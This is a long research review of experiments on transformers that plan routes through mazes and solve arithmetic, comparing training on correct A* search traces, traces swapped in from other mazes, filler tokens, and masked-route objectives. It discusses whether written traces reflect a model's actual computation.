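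For models trained on correct traces, a real but fragile search procedure explains more of the evidence than imitation of style does. When the plan is correct, the search is legal in nearly every case, and trace lengths rank new mazes almost exactly as A* does. Imitating style would not produce either result. It would also predict well-formed lines with the wrong content, but the most common failure is a malformed line. The models almost never break the rule that a new cell must be adjacent to the last closed one, which they can check locally. They much more often break the rule that a cell must be on the open list before it is closed, which requires keeping track of the whole search.

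*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, September 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in arithmetic. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on synthetic word problems that require up to 15 operations. The problem generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check every line of a solution.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Invalid traces among correct answers |
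|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

None of the invalid traces behind these correct answers was marked invalid for an arithmetic error. At 23 operations, about half used the wrong quantities in some step and nearly half failed to parse. As in the mazes, the small calculations stayed correct, while the choice of what to calculate, and eventually the format, went wrong. Doubling the number of training steps did not change this.

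Unlike in the longer-search maze test, correct answers with invalid traces became more common as problems got harder, rising from 20 to 750 among 4,096 problems. Some of these answers may be correct by luck, because all arithmetic is modulo 23 and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time. Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than the position paper. They write that an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

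The format of the trace may be one source of the fragility. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reports that transformers reliably learn breadth-first traversal when the trace spells out the queue, so that the next cell to visit follows from the most recent tokens. They fail at depth-first traversal when the record of visited branches is scattered across the trace. Putting that record next to the current decision fixes this, but in searches that require backtracking, the models still rely on features of the history that happened to predict the right action in training, instead of checking the current state. Restricting which parts of the history the model can attend to when it checks a state fixes this second problem.

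A* traces scatter their open list in the same way. A model could learn, for instance, that the next cell to close was usually created a certain number of lines earlier. That pattern might hold well enough in Wilson mazes but fail in a cave. Such a model would produce legal searches on familiar mazes without having learned A*'s rule for choosing which cell to close next.

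## Training on search traces taken from the wrong maze

If a model searches in its trace, even unreliably, the trace has to be about the maze in the prompt. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by shuffling the A* traces among all 500,000 training mazes, so each maze kept its correct plan but came with a search of an unrelated maze.

The benefit of traces should then disappear if it comes only from executing A* in them. These are the plan accuracies on 1,000 new mazes from each generator:

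| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solution-only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Wilson | Randomised depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Wilson | Drunkard's Walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Wilson | Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
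| Random walls | Drunkard's Walk | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Random walls | Wilson | – | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Kruskal | – | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Random walls | Randomised depth-first | – | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Models trained on Wilson mazes did as well with swapped traces, which come from the wrong maze, as with correct ones. The 3.4-point difference on new Wilson mazes could be due to chance. Models trained on random-wall mazes did better with swapped traces, by 33 points on both random-wall and Drunkard mazes.

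The swapped models never wrote a valid trace. In about 60 percent of their responses, the first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list, usually because the trace began somewhere other than the maze's start. In about a third, the first error was entering a wall. As in their training data, the models described a search of some other maze and then solved the one in the prompt. They must have worked out the route in their layers, because they could not have gotten it from the text of the trace.

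The swapped model's advantage after random-wall training appeared again in repeat runs. With different initial weights, the correct-trace model solved 64.9 percent of random-wall mazes and the swapped model 86.8 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a swapped model on a different shuffle of the traces, and it solved 86.4 percent. They did not report such repeats for Wilson training.

The random-wall results are harder to interpret for two reasons. They include no solution-only model for comparison, so we can't tell whether the swapped traces helped or the correct traces did harm. The swapped model's lead is also largest in mazes with open space, where simply heading for the goal often produces a legal route. In mazes without loops, its lead is only 5 to 9 points.

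### Why a wrong trace can be better than a right one

A model trained on correct traces learns to rely on its trace. As the previous section showed, its plan was usually correct after a legal search and rarely correct after a faulty one, so any mistake in a long trace can make the plan wrong. A model trained on traces from the wrong maze can't rely on its trace, so mistakes in the trace don't make its plan worse.

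The swapped model's trace is also easier to write because it can describe any typical maze, even when the one in the prompt is unusual. After random-wall training, 31.1 percent of the correct-trace model's responses across the five generators contained a malformed line, compared with 4.5 percent of the swapped model's. After Wilson training, the figures were 35.8 and 10.1 percent. This may be why the Wilson-trained swapped model solved some Drunkard mazes while the correct-trace model solved none.

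The two kinds of training therefore probably produced different ways of solving mazes, and the one that bypasses the trace was sometimes more reliable.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. It fell when they swapped a few traces, and rose again as they approached a fully swapped set, which did as well as the fully correct one or better. These are the results between the two ends, before and after further training by reinforcement learning:

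| Share of traces swapped | Correct plans | Valid traces among them | Correct plans after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 81.2% | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 30.3% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

They conclude that traces need to be consistent, not correct, but there is a simpler explanation for the dip. A correct trace begins at the maze's own start and a swapped trace nearly always begins elsewhere, so a model can tell them apart from the first line. It could then learn two separate tasks, solving the maze through the trace and solving it despite the trace. In the half-swapped set, it would have only 25,000 examples of each. Training a model on just the 25,000 correct examples would test whether the swapped ones did any harm. If that model also solved about 62 percent of mazes, the dip would be due to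 having too few examples of each task.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The reinforcement learning used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each maze, the model generates 16 responses, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends on the plan, not the trace. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the models trained on 500,000 mazes, using 10,000 new mazes from the same generator.

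The swapped Wilson model improved from 83.3 to 99.5 percent on new Wilson mazes and from 52.6 to 81.9 percent on depth-first mazes. All of its traces were still invalid. The correct-trace model reached only 89.6 and 62.4 percent on the same two maze types. Neither model improved much on mazes with loops. The swapped model ended at 14.4 percent on Drunkard mazes and 0.4 percent on random walls. No solution-only model received the same training, so we don't know whether the swapped traces contributed to the near-perfect score.

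The effect on trace validity differed between the two correct-trace models. In the Wilson model, the share of correct plans with a valid trace stayed at 97 to 98 percent. In the random-wall model, it fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent, while accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent. As shares of all random-wall test mazes, the results were:

| | Before | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, valid trace | 45.6% | 53.8% | 38.7% |
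| Correct plan, invalid trace | 10.6% | 28.6% | 50.4% |

At first, the model solved more mazes both with and without a valid search. In the second half of training, it solved fewer with a valid search and many more without one. Its errors also became more like those of the swapped models. Across all generators, the share of responses that closed a cell not on the open list rose from 18 to 40 percent, while malformed lines became rarer.

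A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. The Wilson model almost never found a route after a faulty search, so nearly every reward went to a valid trace. The random-wall model found a route after about one faulty search in ten, so training could reinforce faulty searches too.

### What irrelevant tokens could contribute

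The swapped Wilson model solved eight times as many mazes as the solution-only model. One possible explanation is hidden computation, in which the network uses the extra forward passes from the trace to work on the maze and store results that it can use when generating later tokens.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can use meaningless tokens to compute an answer. They trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three tuples in a list sum to zero in every digit, modulo 10. With a row of dots between the list and the answer, the model reached 100 percent accuracy. Without the dots it did much worse, even after five times as many training steps. At each dot, the model can add one pair of tuples and look for a third that completes the sum. At the answer token, it can then check whether any of these searches succeeded.

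This works because the pairs can be checked independently, whereas each step along a corridor depends on the previous one. In theory, a transformer given filler tokens such as dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems that is thought to exclude deciding whether two nodes of a graph are connected. The theory concerns graphs of unlimited size, however, so it does not rule out a network that handles 30×30 mazes.

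Models also had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to add training examples that wrote out the pairwise sums, because ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. Swapped traces include no such demonstration for the maze in the prompt, so hidden computation is a less obvious explanation than it first appears.

Some large language models use filler tokens without being trained to. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 short chains of equations and asked for an immediate answer. Adding filler after the question raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. They could decode intermediate values from the model's internal states at the filler tokens. When they replaced those states with states from a different problem, the model's answer changed in about 35 percent of cases, and in 6 percent it became the other problem's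 answer. Doing the same with a model trained on traces from the wrong maze would show whether the model works on the route while writing its trace.

A second candidate explanation is the traces' consistent format, which Kambhampati and colleagues emphasise. In a task that required adding a number to a remembered fact, Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but counting or letters in scrambled order helped about 10 points less. So regularity seems to matter even when the tokens have no content. But it can't fully explain the maze results, because correct traces are just as regular as swapped ones.

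Valmeekam and colleagues also propose, as a speculation, that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A that makes success more likely:

P(the model solves T given T and A) > P(the model solves T given T alone).

Training would teach the model to produce a helpful trace for each task, though the trace need not mean anything to a person. It might, for example, make an unfamiliar maze look more like the training data before the plan begins. This fits the swapped models' better results on Drunkard mazes. But supervised training on swapped traces can't teach a model which trace suits which maze, because the pairing is random. Reinforcement learning could, because it makes traces that happened to precede correct plans more likely.

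Training on traces could also help even if the traces do nothing at test time. Predicting A* traces teaches a network which cells are adjacent, how costs add up and what corridors look like, even when the traces belong to other mazes. A solution-only model has to learn all this from much less text. Su and colleagues' results make this explanation plausible, because training on traces helped their model even when it wrote none, although their traces belonged to the right mazes.

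| Explanation | What it predicts | A control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Room for hidden computation | Longer filler helps, and internal states at the trace tokens affect the plan | Train with dots in place of the trace; transplant internal states between mazes |
| Consistent format | Any regular text will do | Attach one and the same trace to every maze |
| Learned addition to the prompt | Some traces suit a maze better than others | At test time, replace the model's trace with one it wrote for another maze |
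| Richer training signal | The benefit remains when the model writes no trace | Add some bare plans to the training data and test without a trace |

Valmeekam and colleagues report none of these controls. Training with dots would be especially informative, because dots allow extra computation but contain no information about mazes. A failure would be ambiguous, because Pfau and colleagues found it hard to teach models to use dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that inserted tokens also change positions and attention patterns, so the extra computation might not be the cause of any improvement.

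### Where the content of the trace did matter

The appendix to Valmeekam and colleagues' paper contains evidence against their main conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes not only with correct traces but also with swapped traces and with plans alone:

| Test mazes | Solution-only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
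| Randomised depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Random walls | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

On depth-first mazes, correct traces improved accuracy by 21 points over the solution-only model, while swapped traces brought no improvement. The model evidently used the content of its correct traces, since both kinds of trace provide extra tokens and a consistent format. On Drunkard mazes, correct traces still led to higher accuracy than swapped ones, but the solution-only model was more accurate than both. It may have an advantage there because it doesn't have to write out an unfamiliar search.

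Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their earlier ones. They stress that training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3 percent on Wilson mazes. But the solution-only model improved just as much, so the plans in the training data are enough to explain the gain. They also acknowledge that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes and needed to learn only the answer format. If so, the comparison fits the idea of a richer training signal, because a network that can already handle grids has little to learn from searches of other mazes.

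The arithmetic study by Puduppully and colleagues included both swapped traces and a model trained without traces:

| Training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model's 81.7 percent is lower than the score of the model without traces. The swapped model solved nearly all problems of up to five operations, 37 percent of those with ten and 20 percent of those with fifteen. At 20 operations and beyond, it did little better than a model that always answers zero. A second training run gave similar results. Swapped traces with the right number of operations did too, which rules out a mismatch in length as the cause.

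Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled part of each training trace, putting the words of the first 30 percent of sentences in random order. The model still solved 75 percent of problems with fifteen operations, although the checker rejected every trace. The training traces kept some useful content, since the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers and the rest was intact. When they scrambled the whole trace, accuracy on problems of up to fifteen operations fell to 66.6 percent, below that of the model trained without traces.

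Swapped traces helped a lot in mazes but not at all in arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is because the unfamiliar mazes changed the structure of the task within a fixed grid, whereas the harder arithmetic problems required more steps in sequence. The amount of training data may be another reason. The arithmetic models trained on about 51 million freshly generated problems, while the maze models made four passes over 500,000 mazes. If searches of other mazes mainly teach the network about grids, they should help most when data are scarce.

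Testing the models trained on swapped traces on mazes that require longer searches would help decide between these explanations. Valmeekam and colleagues report that test only for models trained on correct traces. If the arithmetic results carry over, models trained on swapped traces should fail sooner than those trained on correct ones as the required search grows.

### Should anyone read a trace as reasoning?

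Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop calling intermediate tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" traces, because a plausible trace makes people trust a wrong answer. In their own experiment, showing people a model's trace or a summary of it increased their trust whether or not the answer was right. They recommend that users check the answer itself, ideally with an independent program, and that developers optimise traces for accuracy even if nobody can read them. They exempt the commands a model sends to outside software, which must have a meaning outside the model.

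Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than their paper's title suggests. They accept that traces can have a meaning people understand, but deny that traces must have one. The swapped-trace results support this position well, but give weaker support to the further suggestion that any such meaning may be a coincidence inherited from the training data. Qwen's results on depth-first mazes and the arithmetic results are hard to explain if the model makes no use of what its traces contain.

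Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) collects reactions from other researchers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the critical papers of 2025 and maintains that in OpenAI's work on mathematics "the model is reasoning like a human would". He objects specifically to a study by Apple, whose results he attributes to a training quirk in older models, but his objection does not address the maze experiments. William Merrill, a co-author of the paper on dots, agrees with Kambhampati that nothing guarantees that a trace is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov of New York University and Anthropic doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their computation faithfully. The random-wall model's loss of valid traces illustrates his concern.

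In the maze experiments, the model trained on correct traces wrote a valid search followed by a correct plan in 78 percent of new mazes, while the solution-only Wilson model found the route in 10 percent. Answering directly was therefore harder than writing out a search first. This is the opposite of what Kambhampati argued about language models in Quanta Magazine. He said they probably do not describe real reasoning steps before answering, because this would be much harder for them than guessing the answer.

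*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating traces as functional without reading them as explanations. It argues that a language model keeps nothing from one pass to the next except the tokens, so the tokens have to store the state of the computation. That state need not match what the words mean in English. A correct A* trace can store this state because it records which cells the search has reached. The text of a trace swapped in from another maze can't record the progress of a search through the current one, although the network's internal states at those tokens might.

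The blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* is largely sympathetic to Kambhampati and colleagues but goes further, doubting that anyone will ever be able to read the internal processes of language models. In the Quanta essay, Tal Linzen of New York University and Google takes the more practical view that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever one calls it. Neither Wilson-trained model does this on random-wall mazes. The model trained on correct traces solved none of them, and the model trained on swapped traces solved two in a thousand.

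## Solving unseen mazes without any search trace

The solution-only model trained by Valmeekam and colleagues solved only 10 percent of new Wilson mazes. But all the solution-only models described so far learned by next-token prediction, so the training method could explain their failures, and traces may be less necessary than these results suggest. Nolte tested this by changing the training objective and leaving out traces.

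### Predicting hidden parts of the route

Next-token training always presents a route in the same order. In the 3×3 maze from the first section, the model predicts (0,1) after (0,2), then (0,0) after (0,2) and (0,1), and so on. Nolte's models are instead given the maze with some or all of the route's tokens hidden, and they have to predict all the hidden ones. A model might be given (0,2) and (0,0) and have to predict the cells between and after them, or it might be given none of the route.

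The objective is called MLM-U, short for masked language modelling with a uniform masking rate. For each training batch, a program draws a rate μ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and hides each route token with probability μ. If M is the set of hidden positions, training minimises the average of

−Σ_{i∈M} log p(x_i | maze, all x_j with j not in M).

The maze, start and goal in the prompt always stay visible to the model. At test time, the model writes the route one token at a time, always choosing the most probable token. It never writes a search trace.

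Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, showed that MLM-U, with suitable weights, amounts to learning to write a sequence in every possible order. They also tried it on a star-shaped graph, where the model must name the nodes on the path from the centre to a given end point. MLM-U reached 100 percent, while next-token training reached 50 percent, no better than picking a path at random, because the model could learn to work out each later node from the one before it without looking ahead.

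Nolte trained on 100,000 mazes of each kind and size, and tested on 2,000 new ones from the same generator. A route counted only if it matched the stored one exactly:

| Mazes | Training | Parameters | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised depth-first | Next token | 8 million | 45.2% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Randomised depth-first | MLM-U | 8 million | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Random walls | Next token | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
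| Random walls | Next token | 175 million | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Random walls | Next token, with A* traces | 175 million | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Random walls | MLM-U | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

The next-token results for random-wall mazes come from Lehnert and colleagues, whose mazes Nolte reused. On the 20×20 and 30×30 mazes, a small model trained without search traces did better than a model 22 times its size trained with them. The two models tied on the 10×10 mazes.

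The comparison on random walls is not controlled, however. Nolte's models made up to 3,000 passes through the training mazes, while those of Lehnert and colleagues made 64. Nolte's 8-million-parameter model also has 20 layers in the encoder and 20 in the decoder, while the 15-million-parameter model has six in each. The extra depth should help a model that writes no search trace. The comparison on depth-first mazes is fairer, because Nolte trained both kinds of model on the same data and with the same number of parameters. The next-token models used a decoder-only design, which had worked better for them than the encoder-decoder. The gap was still 75 points on 30×30 mazes.

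The lead over the trace-trained model is less certain. That model had to reproduce the whole A* trace as well as the plan, so some of the 30 percent of attempts counted as failures may have ended in a correct route. Nolte's model had to match only the route, but its score is probably too low as well, because some of the routes marked wrong were as short as the expected one. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), which trains models without traces on 20×20 mazes modelled on Maze-Hard, avoids this problem by accepting any shortest route.

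Even with these reservations, a solution-only model trained on next-token prediction is a poor guide to what a transformer can do without a trace. Traces may have helped in the earlier experiments partly because they made up for a weak training method. This would also help explain why swapped traces worked, since almost any richer training signal might improve on such a low baseline.

### Why filling gaps might help

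Nolte attributes the improvement to MLM-U making the model predict many steps ahead and backwards. One of Nolte's experiments suggests that predicting ahead is not enough. The program picked a point on the route and hid everything after it, so the model always had to predict the whole rest of the route from the part before that point. On 10×10 random-wall mazes, the model trained this way got fewer than 4 percent of routes right, compared with 98.5 percent for MLM-U.

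It is surprising that the variant does so badly, because next-token prediction reached 93.6 percent on these mazes. The remainder always includes the next token, so the variant trains everything that next-token prediction trains. One plausible reason for the poor result is that the variant lacks the easy gap-filling exercises that MLM-U produces. When MLM-U hides only a few cells, the model has to connect two visible points that are close together, and the gaps grow as more cells are hidden. The variant never shows a later part of the route, so it has none of these exercises between predicting the last cell and finding a whole route.

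MLM-U also makes memorising harder. A next-token model makes the same 40 predictions each time it trains on a 40-token route, whereas MLM-U can hide the route's tokens in about a trillion different combinations. On 10×10 depth-first mazes, the next-token model fitted its training mazes faster than the MLM-U model but levelled off below 50 percent accuracy on new ones. The MLM-U model needed only 25,000 training mazes to solve all the new mazes of that size.

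Some of the remaining errors came mainly from low numerical precision rather than poor pathfinding. The model solved 40 percent of 30×30 depth-first mazes when it used 16-bit numbers for token positions, and 93.8 percent when it used 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, its routes were generally right but skipped some cells and repeated others.

The model must do much of the planning inside its layers. If each of its 40 layers extended a search by one cell, the search would reach at most 40 cells ahead when the model chose the first turn, and many routes in 30×30 depth-first mazes are much longer than that. The model therefore either uses a faster method, such as joining short stretches of corridor into longer ones, or picks the right branch from some feature of these mazes.

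Writing the route probably helps too, because the network makes a new pass over the maze and the route so far before each token. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) trained a 6-million-parameter model with a similar objective on 48,000 of these depth-first mazes, each 10×10. That model can fill in several tokens at once, but it was most accurate filling in one at a time. A depth-first maze has only one direct route, so a model that had computed it completely in the first pass would be just as accurate writing it all at once. Apparently the model relies on the cells it has already written.

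### The same maze in a different frame

Nolte tested each model only on mazes from its own training generator, so the models may have learned shortcuts specific to those mazes. Filling in dead ends would solve the depth-first mazes but not those with random walls, so the 85.5 percent success rate on the latter is better evidence of a general method.

A test on other grid sizes had a striking result. Nolte took models trained on 20×20 depth-first mazes and gave them 10×10 ones, written with the same tokens for the cells:

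| Training | 10×10 maze alone | 10×10 maze in the corner of a 20×20 maze |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 21% | 29% |
| MLM-U | 0% | 100% |

The MLM-U model could solve every small maze, but only when the prompt looked like those in training. A 10×10 maze without loops has 99 connections to list and a 20×20 maze has 399, so a small maze on its own produces a prompt about a quarter of the usual length. The Wilson-trained model of Valmeekam and colleagues, discussed earlier, also scored zero on mazes whose prompts were always shorter than its training prompts. Nolte's result shows that a model can score zero on such mazes even when it is able to solve all of them.

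The models solved no mazes larger than 20×20. Nolte attributes this to transformers' general difficulty with longer inputs. This format also gives every cell its own token, so the model would never have learned the tokens for more than half the cells in a 30×30 maze. The test therefore can't show how large a maze the models' internal method could handle.

### Transfer to maps the model already knew

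In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) more cleanly separated generalization to new maps from generalization to longer routes. They trained eight-layer transformers to output only a list of moves (north, east, south or west), with no search trace. Their maps are grids with some connections blocked, and every cell has its own name. The prompt gives only the names of the start and the goal, so the model has to know the map already.

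The model first learned the maps by training on 10 million random walks. Tong and colleagues then fine-tuned it on shortest routes of up to 20 moves in a single map of 50×40 cells. They tested it by asking for shortest routes in three other maps of 30×30, 40×40 and 50×50 cells, which shared no cells with the first and differed in how many connections were blocked. Any shortest route counted as correct. At the lengths used in training, the model succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

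The random walks covered all the maps, including the three test maps that Tong and colleagues call "entirely unseen". The walks came to about 1.3 billion tokens for some 7,000 cells. Only the shortest-route training excluded the test maps.

After training on the random walks alone, the model always produced a valid path but never a shortest one, and its paths were around 14 times as long as necessary. This shows that the model had not yet learned to take shortest routes. Tong and colleagues also present it as proof that the first stage did not reveal how to solve the task, but elsewhere they define a valid path as one that reaches the goal by legal moves. If "valid" means the same here, the model could already get from any start to any goal before it was trained on any shortest routes. It would have scored 100 percent under the rule of Valmeekam and colleagues, who accept any legal route.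 The walks may also have taught it roughly how far apart two cells are, since nearby cells tend to follow each other sooner in a walk.

An earlier version of the paper, *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, compares the model to someone who has learned to walk shortest paths in New York and then receives a map of Paris. The way the model learns the new map is closer to wandering around Paris for a very long time. A person can read a new map in minutes, but this model would need further training before it could answer any question about another city.

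The experiment does show that the model can learn a rule in one map and use it in others. It was shown shortest routes in only one map, but it switched from wandering to taking shortest routes in the others too. A table of memorised routes could not have produced that change, so something in the network must represent "take the shortest way" separately from the map. This is a weaker form of transfer than solving a layout that first appears in the prompt, which Nolte's models did, though only for layouts of a familiar kind.

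A probe, which is a small network trained to read a quantity from a model's internal states, gives a hint of what the rule might be. Tong and colleagues trained one on the first map to read the remaining distance to the goal, in ten classes that each span two moves. On a different map, it was right 86 percent of the time in the best layer. A model that tracks this distance could plan by moving to a neighbouring cell that is closer to the goal, but the probe does not show that the model uses the distance in this way.

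Training on more start–goal pairs helped more than training on more routes for each pair. With a fixed budget of training examples, success on the test maps was 94 percent when every example had a different pair, and 82 percent when there were fewer pairs with 32 different shortest routes for each. The pairs also needed to cover much of the training map. When they used only 4 percent of its cells, making many more pairs from those cells raised success from 8 to just 29 percent. With 32 percent of the cells, the same change raised it from 47 to 91 percent. The model can probably memorise every pairing of a few cells, so training on them does little to make it learn a rule.

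### Why longer routes fail

Success fell sharply when the shortest route had more than 20 moves. The drop was almost the same on the training map and the test maps, so unfamiliar maps did not cause it.

A long route might fail just because it contains more places to go wrong. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two halves short enough to fall within the training range, and asked the model to solve each half separately. The success rate on whole routes then breaks down as

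P(whole) = P(whole | both halves) · P(both halves) + P(whole, but not both halves).

| | 21 to 30 moves | 31 to 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| A given half solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route solved, when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Whole route solved, although one or both halves are not | 8.2% | 6.1% |

For the longer group, the formula gives 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530. If only the halves had become harder, the result would have been 0.811 × 0.796 + 0.082, or about 73 percent. Harder halves therefore explain only four or five points of the 24-point fall. Most of the fall comes from routes where the model can solve both halves but not the whole route.

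Tong and colleagues call this "recursive instability", meaning that the model cannot reliably keep applying a rule it has learned. But the split also makes the task easier by giving the model a cell halfway along a shortest route, and finding such a cell is a large part of planning. If the model chooses moves by estimating its distance to the goal, it may have no good estimate for goals more than 20 moves away, since its shortest-route training never included any.

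The figures fit this second explanation quite well. Suppose that every move made while the goal is more than 20 moves away has a 3.6 percent chance of ruining the route, and that later moves are safe whenever both halves are solvable. Routes of 21 to 30 moves contain 5.5 risky moves on average, and routes of 31 to 40 contain 15.5. The model should then solve about 82 and 57 percent of them, close to the observed 81.1 and 58.9. An equal risk on every move does not fit, because the risk would have to be almost twice as high in the longer group. Two data points can't settle the matter, but the position of the first wrong move in each failed route could, because most errors should come early if the model lacks an estimate for distant goals.

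The types of error support the same conclusion. On routes of 10 to 20 moves, 80 percent of failures reached the goal by a detour and the rest never reached it. On routes of 40 to 50 moves, 49 percent of failures never reached the goal. Only 6 percent of failures on these longer routes involved an illegal move, so the model still followed the maze's layout but often failed to find a route to the goal.

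Neither reinforcement learning nor repeated sampling removed the problem. Tong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from various stages of the supervised training, rewarding the model for each correct shortest route. This never produced better results than the best supervised model on new maps or longer routes, although it was more stable over many training passes. However, it used the same training questions, so the model was never rewarded for a route of more than 20 moves. Taking the most frequent or the shortest of ten sampled answers improved success at all lengths, but success still declined with length. Even with the shortest of ten answers, the reinforcement-trained model did only about as well as the supervised model did with one.

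Tong and colleagues raised success on routes of 30 moves to nearly 90 percent by adding routes of 32 and 34 moves, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. Adding routes of 22 and 24 moves helped little, even at 12 percent of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves made performance worse. The model had not learned to go beyond its training, because the added examples put 30 moves within the training range. But the improvement shows that eight layers are enough for routes of this length, so the earlier limit at 20 moves came from the training data, not the depth of the network.

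Models that write traces have the same weakness. Valmeekam and colleagues' A* imitator lost about three quarters of its accuracy on searches up to 1.3 times as long as the longest in training. Tong and colleagues' model still found a shortest route in 53 percent of cases at 1.5 to 2 times the trained length. The two declines are not directly comparable, because the second study measured the length of the route rather than the search, and used maps the model already knew.

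## A* traces in pretrained vision-language models

A model trained only on mazes can fail on larger grids because the coordinate tokens are unfamiliar, but a pretrained language model has already learned to use numbers. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned such models on small maps and measured their performance separately on larger maps, more distant goals, longer routes and routes of an unusual shape.

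The study appeared in February 2026 and was revised in November. Its main model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters that accepts images and text. In the task, FrozenLake, a player must reach a treasure without stepping into a hole. The model receives the whole map and outputs a list of moves. Any safe route that ends on the treasure counts as correct. The 1,000 training maps range from 3×3 to 6×6, and their routes average only 3.5 moves.

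### What the model reads and writes

The model receives each map in one of four forms: an image, a prose description, a grid of characters, or the coordinates of the player, the treasure and the holes. The written reasoning has five formats. In the "description" format, each step contains the direction of the treasure, whether a hole blocks it, and the chosen move. The "grid" and "coordinates" formats restate the map after every move, and the other two combine the description with either the grid or the coordinates. All five follow a correct route from start to finish and explore no dead ends, so they are not search traces.

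The sixth format is an A* trace. For the 3×3 maze from the first section, it would record this search:

| Step | Cell explored | Open list afterwards, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,2), the start | (0,1) |
| 2 | (0,1) | (1,1), (0,0) |
| 3 | (1,1) | (1,0), (0,0), (2,1) |
| 4 | (1,0), the goal | – |

Each step also lists the closed cells and gives the parent of every new cell, and the trace ends by following the parents back from the goal. Unlike the traces of Lehnert and colleagues, this format writes out the open list and the parents. But it leaves out the costs, so the model must compute g + h in its layers to put a new cell in the right place on the list.

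Neuhaus and colleagues used A* traces only with coordinate input, so their vision-language model ran A* from text. The study does not show whether it could do so from an image. Images were the weakest input throughout. Without writing any reasoning, the model solved 74 percent of new maps of the training sizes from images and 87 percent from coordinates.

### Larger maps and more distant goals

The distance between start and goal is the larger of the horizontal and the vertical distance, which never exceeds 5 in training. To vary distance without varying size, Neuhaus and colleagues also placed the small training maps at random positions inside 10×10 maps, trained new models on these, and tested them on other 10×10 maps. These are the results with coordinate input:

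| Reasoning format | Training sizes | 7×7 to 10×10, any distance | 7×7 to 10×10, distance 6 or more | Always 10×10, distance 2–5 | Always 10×10, distance 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% | 71% | 0% |
| Description | 91% | 59% | 9% | 63% | 0% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 88% | 75% | 79% | 36% |
| Coordinates + description | 95% | 92% | 83% | 88% | 55% |
| A* | 98% | 89% | 74% | 95% | 62% |

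Increasing only the map size is a mild test, because even in 10×10 maps a randomly placed start and goal are only 4.5 cells apart on average, which is within the training range. Once the distance exceeds that range, the model without written reasoning nearly always fails. The A* model's success rate falls more slowly, from 85 percent at distance 6 to 46 percent at distance 9 in the fixed-size test. The A* model also failed on longer routes, as in the previous section. The longest training route had 14 moves, and the model still solved some maps with routes of 15 moves but failed beyond that.

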